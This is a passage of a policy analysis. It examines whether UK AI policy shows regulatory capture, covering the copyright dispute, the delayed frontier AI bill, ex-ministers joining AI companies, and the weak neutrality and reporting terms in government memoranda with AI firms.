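The UK government hasn't moved decisively towards the creators either. In July 2026, after a US court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, publishers urged ministers to make AI companies license their content (Koopman 2026, *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row*). A consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's face or voice) was due in the summer, but in a mid-October letter on the House of Commons committees' website, the chair of the culture committee was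 still asking when it would start.

The courts have left the main question open too. Getty Images sued the image-generator company Stability AI, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The remaining dispute has reached the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Creators therefore keep strong formal rights that are hard to enforce against models trained abroad.

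### Does the copyright dispute pass the test?

On a reasonable account of the public interest, Britain should loosen copyright law only if the country gains more from the extra AI development than creators lose. Evidence could settle this in principle, but the government didn't have it. It admitted in its report that it was uncertain how much investment a reform would bring and how much that investment would benefit the economy. Nobody, including the companies, can yet show whether the opt-out would have helped or harmed the public.

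The charge of capture fails on the main question. The second requirement, a shift in policy, is only half met, because ministers proposed a change that favoured developers but never made it. The third is even harder to meet, because although companies wanted looser rules, a Conservative government had already proposed something similar in 2022.

The same standard should apply to the creative industries, which won the dispute over the copyright exception. Carpenter and Moss accept that interests other than the regulated industry can capture a policy, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that professions and media companies threatened by AI could sway a regulator. Squire Patton Boggs' *UK Government Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that well-known figures lobbied against the exception. By Stigler's reasoning,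 their success would show that the creative industries had captured DSIT. That conclusion would be just as hasty, because ministers also couldn't show that the reform would work, which was a good reason to stop.

Transparency is a better example for the critics. Most respondents wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training material, and the creative industries strongly supported making this compulsory. Technology companies also supported transparency but wanted it high-level and industry-led. The government decided to work with industry and experts on best practice and to watch how other countries' rules worked. In August 2026 it gave much the same answer to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which asked for a legal duty to disclose.

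This is close to what the companies asked for, and it matters because creators can't easily sue or negotiate a licence if they don't know whose work a company used. Disclosure is plausibly in the public interest, and the result suits the industry, but evidence that the companies' lobbying caused the decision is missing. Ministers may have had a respectable reason to wait, such as wanting to see how the EU's new transparency rules worked before copying them. Earlier drafts of the March report and notes of officials' meetings with both sides would help to show which explanation is right.

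### The AI bill that never came

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the planned bill partly to align with the Trump administration. By December 2026 the government still hadn't introduced it. Birhane and colleagues list the delay among examples of governments undermining regulation.

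Kanishka Narayan defended the lack of a bill at the Labour conference in late September 2026. He said that copyright law already made it illegal to build a frontier language model in Britain, and that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), the lawyer John Buyers replies that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work in Britain risks a civil lawsuit but probably isn't committing a crime, and it can train lawfully on works it owns or has licensed.

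A larger problem with Narayan's argument is that copyright law does not address the dangers of a model that a company trains in California and sells in Britain. It was also an odd law for him to rely on, since Labour had originally wanted to relax it.

In October the government proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). A captured government would probably have avoided this, because no company that wanted to be left alone would have asked for it. However, the proposal still needed Parliament's approval, and the powers would be useful only if ministers were willing to use them.

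Pressure for a fuller law continued after the proposal. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including no statutory access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a release. The cross-party committee of MPs recommended new legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm. Two weeks later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would first seek common international standards, using its 2027 G20 presidency.

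The case for capture is stronger here than with copyright. The committee clearly describes the public interest, and the government has failed to deliver a promised law that would have restricted the companies. That could be corrosive capture if the companies caused the failure, but no published document shows that they did. Some AI companies support regulation in public, but Wei and colleagues note that many are much less supportive in private, so their public statements don't settle whether they caused the failure.

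Jonathan Reynolds warned that Britain could lose access to new models if it legislated, which suggests that companies could have influenced the decision by privately threatening to withhold them. Such a threat would count as action by the industry under Carpenter and Moss's test. But the best-documented interruption of Britain's access, in September 2026, followed a request from the White House. Constantin also placed Reynolds's remarks at the end of a week of warnings from MI6 and the prime minister, so the government was almost certainly not trying to keep the subject quiet.

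### From office to the companies

Two former senior ministers have taken jobs with companies that signed memoranda with the British government. Rishi Sunak, who set up the AI Safety Institute as prime minister in 2023, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, joined OpenAI at the end of 2025 to run OpenAI for Countries.

For two years after leaving office, former ministers had to ask the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments about any new job. Rishi Sunak had been out of office for 15 months, so he needed its advice on his role at Anthropic. The committee warned that people could see the role as giving Anthropic unfair access and influence. It advised him not to use confidential information from his time in office and, until July 2026, not to lobby the government for Anthropic or advise the company on bids for British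 government contracts. Sunak said he would not advise on British policy and would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife.

Osborne had left government more than nine years earlier, so the two-year rule no longer applied to him. His job of making agreements with states is much closer to government business than Sunak's. Britain's register of consultant lobbyists does not cover him because he is an OpenAI employee.

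The committee had no power to block an appointment or punish anyone who ignored its advice. The government abolished it in October 2025 and gave its work on former ministers to the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards. Ministers who seriously break the rules are now expected to repay any severance pay, which is a modest deterrent for someone with a well-paid job at an AI company.

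Neither move explains the memorandum with the company concerned. Anthropic signed eight months before it appointed Sunak, who was by then an opposition MP, and OpenAI signed about five months before it hired Osborne. Ministers might also go easy on an industry because they hope to work in it later. Sunak did choose voluntary testing over legislation in 2023, but he was already very rich and gave the pay away, so money is an unlikely motive. He probably thought it was too early for a law.

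The moves matter more for what happens next, because both men know how British ministers make decisions and whom to call, and Sunak's lobbying restriction ended in July 2026. The evidence is stronger in a French case. Two of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described how Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. That links a person to a particular rule, and nothing comparable has come out about Sunak or Osborne.

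People also move from AI companies to AISI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. As Kwak worries, staff like him may bring the industry's assumptions with them, but without such staff AISI would depend even more on what companies choose to tell it.

### Other explanations for the same decisions

Ministers could have made all these choices without any company capturing them. They may have been competing for investment. The UK government described Britain as having stronger protection for rights holders, and less flexibility for AI developers, than many other countries. A minister who wanted data centres and research jobs could have concluded that the law needed changing without hearing from a lobbyist. This explanation fits the December 2024 proposal well. It also fits the government's caution in March 2026, because by then officials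 had looked for evidence that reform would bring significant investment and found little.

Companies still benefit when governments compete like this, and they can encourage it by making investment plans sound conditional, as OpenAI did when it paused Stargate UK. But Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires the industry to act deliberately and effectively, so a government that relaxes its rules only in the hope of attracting investors may be making a mistake but isn't captured.

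American pressure is a better explanation for the missing bill. It fits the timing of the 2025 delay, the tariff threats over the Digital Services Tax and the White House's request in September 2026. But American companies lobby Washington too. If one of them asked US officials to press Britain to drop the bill, that would be indirect industry influence, and the evidence would be in Washington rather than London. The US government and the companies shouldn't be treated as one, though, since the Pentagon has spent much of 2026 trying to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain.

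Ministers' own convictions probably explain more than critics allow. Conservative and Labour governments both proposed looser copyright rules within three years, and both promoted AI as a source of growth. The origin of those convictions matters because Carpenter and Moss count a shared way of thinking as capture only if companies deliberately created it for their own benefit and it harmed the public. None of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, although seven worried about deference to its executives.

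One way to tell conviction from cultural capture is to see how ministers respond to strong opposition. Officials who can think only in the industry's terms would probably struggle to understand its critics and keep returning to the same answer. On copyright, both governments retreated, and Labour published the weaknesses in its own case. On the AI bill, ministers have changed their reasons more than their position. In September they said existing law already covered the problem, and by December they said no single country could pass such a bill. The first reason was wrong, and the second is hard to reconcile with the inspection powers they were seeking from Parliament between those two statements.

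## How the agreements differ and which safeguards exist

Outsiders can seldom prove regulatory capture after it happens, so the limits that officials and companies accept in advance matter. The memoranda set few such limits. Most contain a sentence about fair purchasing, but almost none cover the company's influence on regulation. Only the California attorney general's agreement with OpenAI gives anyone the means to enforce its terms.

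### The texts side by side

DSIT's memoranda with Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI share a column because their legal terms are almost the same. The Chilean column relies mainly on a GDA article from El Mercurio, a newspaper that saw the three-page text. "Not published" means the relevant wording doesn't appear to be public.

| | UK with Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI | UK with Google DeepMind | Australia with Anthropic | Chile with OpenAI | California attorney general with OpenAI |
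|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 February, 16 June and 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 1 April 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 27 October 2025 |
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding | No legal effect | Not binding | Written to bind both sides |
| Duration | No end date | 36 months | No end date | Not published | Until both sides agree in writing to end it |
| Money | None mentioned | No financial commitments | None mentioned | No investment or minimum purchase | OpenAI's nonprofit pays for reviews of major changes |
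| Neutrality in procurement | One sentence | No advantage or disadvantage, including for affiliates | No preference in procurement or grants | Not published; minister promises a tender | Not covered |
| Neutrality in regulatory decisions | Nothing | Nothing | No preference | Not published | Not covered; both sides keep their rights in other cases |
| Conflict of interest | Nothing | No intent to create one in future procurements | Nothing | Not published | Policies and independent directors within OpenAI |
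| Data | No terms on sharing | Privacy law applies; personal data needs a separate agreement | No terms on sharing | Left to future contracts | OpenAI gives the attorney general timely information |
| Is the text public? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not published | Yes |
| Reporting of results | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Not published | Public report at least once a year |

Three days after the Chilean signing, the El Mostrador opinion column *Ministra Lincolao, muéstrenos lo que firmó* (2026) asked the science minister to show the public what she had signed. It argued that signing first and asking questions later may suit business people, who risk their own money, but that a minister risks everybody's information. The ministry could easily publish the three pages, unless the agreement's confidentiality terms cover the text itself.

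The full text might also show how deeply the partnership involves the ministry itself. According to GDA, one aim is to explore support for the ministry's own technological infrastructure, so OpenAI could help equip the ministry that presented Chile's AI bill. CNN Chile reported that members of parliament have asked why the minister chose OpenAI. Australia has a better answer to that question because it publicly invites any leading AI company to propose an arrangement.

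Other memoranda have firmer terms on money and time. MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, a press release from Singapore's digital ministry, puts OpenAI's commitment under its memorandum with the ministry at more than S$300 million. ElevenLabs has a three-year research partnership with AISI, but its broader memorandum with DSIT has no end date.

### Purchasing gets a clause and regulation doesn't

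DSIT apparently had no standard procurement neutrality clause and has used at least four versions. The clause in its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI provides that they do not "prejudice against" future procurement decisions. DSIT dropped the stray "against" from its June 2025 memorandum with Cohere, but the word appears again in the OpenAI one, from July. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025) has a third version, and Google DeepMind's memorandum has a fourth, much longer one.

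All four versions concern purchasing, probably because a company that unfairly loses a government contract can sue, so lawyers pay attention to the risk. When an AI company gets more say than others over a bill, nobody loses a contract, and a competitor or campaign group would struggle to bring a case.

Of the adoption memoranda whose texts are public, only Australia's with Anthropic and Microsoft disclaim preferential treatment in regulatory decisions. In its general description of these arrangements, however, the Australian Government promises only that they contain no financial commitments or procurement preferences. It doesn't mention regulation, although a company probably cares at least as much about regulation as about government grants.

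In Britain, neither DSIT's memorandum with ElevenLabs nor the one with Nvidia mentions regulatory decisions or conflicts of interest. The Nvidia memorandum supports university research on AI in telecoms, partly to strengthen Britain's influence in the bodies that set global standards. Nvidia sells hardware that some standards could favour. It is normal and often necessary for industry engineers to help set standards, but the memorandum has no rule on disclosing the company's interest.

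A better example is Synthesia, a British company that makes AI video tools, many of them for staff training. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Synthesia on AI opportunities* (2026), the company is to help DSIT with "shaping future AI skills targets, priorities and initiatives". The two sides will also explore where public bodies could use AI video for learning. More ambitious training targets would give Synthesia more potential customers, and targets that favoured the kind of training it sells might give it more still. It may well give good advice, but the only protection in the text concerns procurement. The printed signature date is also a year too early, which suggests that nobody checked the document closely.

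Google DeepMind's memorandum remains the only British one among these that mentions conflicts of interest, and only those affecting future procurements.

### Why a disclaimer isn't a check

The Australian disclaimer has some value because a regulator can quote it when refusing Anthropic a favour, and a competitor can quote it when complaining about one. But it covers only preferential treatment conferred by the memorandum, so officials can still favour a company without contradicting the disclaimer. For example, if an official showed Anthropic a draft rule two weeks before its competitors saw it, the preferential treatment would come from the official, not the memorandum.

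The clause in Google DeepMind's memorandum has a different weakness. It says DSIT and the company have "no intent" to do anything that could cause an organisational conflict of interest, but such conflicts are rarely intentional. DSIT's own conflict arose from its combination of roles. The clause also doesn't require anyone to look for conflicts, record them or disclose them.

The California Attorney General (2025) obtained duties that are easier to check. OpenAI's nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before major changes, and the 21 days don't begin until the notice contains all the material facts. OpenAI also has deadlines. For example, within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides the chair of the safety committee must sit only on the nonprofit's board.

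Such terms let outsiders check progress. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's compliance. It found that OpenAI had about two months left to choose the extra nonprofit-only director and hadn't yet done so. OpenAI had appointed two new directors, but each joined both boards and runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The first public report on the company's mission was also due soon. None of this was a breach at the time, but the coalition could say precisely what would count as one. No one could write a similar review of DSIT's memorandum with OpenAI, because it contains no deadlines.

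The review also exposed gaps in the Californian terms. OpenAI's company board decides for itself which directors count as independent. The agreement gives the nonprofit's safety committee the right to approve decisions on "safety and security", but OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it interprets those words. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed. The public learned this through Elon Musk's lawsuit rather than through a disclosure required by the memorandum.

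A British memorandum could include commitments that Parliament can check without becoming a contract. For example, the department could promise to publish any written advice from the company on AI regulation within 60 days, and to keep the officials who run the partnership from drafting rules that apply to the company. Its permanent secretary, the most senior civil servant, could then tell Parliament each year whether the department had done both. Courts still could not enforce these promises, but they would be specific enough for an MP to get a yes-or-no answer on whether the department had kept them.

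### What British law catches anyway

Officials remain subject to ordinary law whatever a memorandum contains. To see what that law covers, suppose a department signs a memorandum with an AI company and holds six months of workshops with it. The department then runs a tender for an assistant to answer the public's questions, and the company wins. During the same months, other officials in the department are drafting a bill on AI safety.

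The Procurement Act 2023 covers the tender if the contract is worth more than about £135,000. If the department consults companies about what it needs, it must normally publish a notice of this or explain why it hasn't. It must also prevent those discussions from giving a company an unfair advantage. Before advertising the contract, it must prepare a conflicts assessment, which lists conflicts of interest and the steps taken to deal with them. The assessment must also cover any situation that could make a reasonable person wrongly believe a conflict exists, which could include a recent memorandum with one of the bidders.

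The Act does much less about the kind of conflict that DSIT had. It defines conflicts by the personal, professional or financial interests that people such as officials and ministers have in the result, so an official who owned shares in the AI company would clearly have one. A department that needs the company's cooperation on testing doesn't fit the definition easily, even if every official in it feels pressure to keep that cooperation. The department also doesn't have to publish its conflicts assessment, and only suppliers can sue under the Act, usually within 30 days.

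Workshops held before anyone plans a purchase may not count as consulting the market. Free help can also fall outside the Act's main rules, which apply to contracts "for pecuniary interest", meaning broadly that the supplier gets something of financial value in return. A company that lends engineers for nothing may gain a lot later, as the unpaid GOV.UK contract showed, but the Act is designed around what the government pays.

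Freedom of information law applies more widely because it isn't limited to purchases. Anyone could ask for the workshop agendas, the company's comments on the bill or the number of projects that came out of the memorandum, and the department would normally have 20 working days to answer. One request showed that DSIT had run no trials under the OpenAI memorandum, and another revealed which models Humphrey used.

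A requester has to know what to ask for, and the department can refuse a request that would take more than about 24 hours of work. It can also withhold material on policy still in development or on commercial interests if it decides that secrecy serves the public better. The company's comments on a bill could fall under both exemptions. The law covers only recorded information, so if a company's representative makes a persuasive argument in conversation and nobody writes it down, there is nothing to release. Australia's releases show how much a similar law can uncover when officials keep written records.

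Published lists of ministers' meetings would show that the minister had met the company. They come out quarterly under the Ministerial Code, which the prime minister enforces, rather than under a statute. The Guardian used official records to report Peter Kyle's dinners with Sam Altman. In the imaginary case, the lists would probably omit the workshops, because few of the officials there would be senior enough for their meetings to be listed.

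In 2021 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an independent body that advises the prime minister on ethics, recommended monthly lists of meetings that would also cover directors and special advisers. The government widened the lists in 2023, but not as far as the committee recommended. Going further would mostly add clerical work, though some officials might also skip useful meetings to save themselves the trouble of reporting them.

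The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard would cover the assistant. Government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting it. The record describes the tool's purpose, how it works, who supplied it and how people supervise it. DSIT published one for Consult. The standard is the only one of the four safeguards aimed specifically at AI, but it is government policy, not a statutory duty, and departments were slow to comply. In March 2025, the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, found that departments had published only 33 records by January.

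The standard might not apply if the officials drafting the bill used the company's chatbot to summarise research or improve a paragraph. The public wouldn't be using the chatbot directly, and the department could argue that the chatbot had little influence on the decision. Officials would then have no general duty to disclose that they had used a company's model while working on a law about that company.

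British law would therefore protect the tender fairly well and give the public a reasonable chance of learning about the assistant. It would protect the bill much less. A journalist might discover the minister's meetings and, months later, perhaps some of the company's comments, but none of these rules would stop the same officials from both negotiating the partnership and writing the law.

### What it would cost to do better

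Publishing results would be the easiest reform. The Public Accounts Committee also found that the government had no systematic way of collecting what departments learned from AI pilots. A short annual report on each memorandum, listing projects started, finished and abandoned, might take an official two weeks to write. Five reports would take ten working weeks a year, which is very little for partnerships that ministers describe as nationally important.

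Officials who know that failures will be made public may choose safer projects, and companies may be less willing to lend staff to risky ones. But the government has published detailed figures on GOV.UK Chat, including its early inaccuracies, without deterring Anthropic. An annual report would also have given a proper answer to the MP who asked about deliverables under the memoranda.

OpenAI's duty to report in California is a poor model in one respect, because the company writes the report about itself. A government should write its own report and let the company comment. Not For Private Gain suggested that OpenAI give specific figures for the staff, money and technology available to the safety committee instead of describing its support in general terms. Governments should also give figures where they tend to describe partnerships as "deepening".

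Expiry dates have had less attention from MPs and think tanks, though they would be easy to add. DSIT's memoranda with Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI continue indefinitely, although the department that signed them no longer exists. An expiry date would at least force a minister to decide whether each one is still worth having. A renewal could become another publicity event, but ministers could avoid this by publishing a review of the results first. Research partnerships may need longer terms, because AISI's scientists can't plan a three-year study around a memorandum that ends after one year.

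Separating the promotion of AI from the writing of rules would come closer to fixing the cause of the problem, but it would cost more. In 2019 the Institute for Government estimated that setting up a new department costs about £15 million in the first year, and that lost productivity can add as much as £34 million. Dunlop's defence of DSIT gives another reason for caution, since people who understand both AI and government are scarce and splitting them up can leave each team weaker. The break-up of DSIT had many of these drawbacks but did not separate promotion from rule-writing.

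Ministers could get much of the benefit without another reorganisation. Different officials could handle the partnerships and the legislation, under different ministers, with a written record of what the two groups share. This would be awkward, because those drafting the law need to know what the companies can do. They could still talk to the companies, as long as the people who want something from a company weren't also deciding how strictly to regulate it. California's attorney general was able to sue OpenAI while other state officials were completing a purchase from it, which would have been harder if one office had handled both.

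The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed the most ambitious change in 2024, when it called for legal powers for AISI, including access to models as a condition of operating in Britain. The Commons business committee's November 2026 report also called for compulsory access and reporting. The government has responded with its proposed inspection powers and with Jonathan Reynolds's warning that companies might keep their newest models out of Britain, which would do real harm, some of it to British businesses. Not all the companies oppose binding rules. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law, though SB 53 is weaker than the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal because it doesn't require access for testing.

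Making every memorandum binding would be a mistake. Lawyers would spend months on promises to hold workshops, ministers would be tied to a company whose products may soon be out of date, and a binding deal on AI tools might need a competitive tender first. Binding terms make more sense for a few subjects, such as access for testers, incident reports, and the handling of public data. Governments also need to ask for these terms while the company still needs something from them. OpenAI accepted enforceable duties in California when it needed the attorney general's consent to restructure. Britain has no such consent to give, but it awards contracts and helps data centres in AI Growth Zones get planning permission and power, and it could attach conditions to both kinds of support before granting them.
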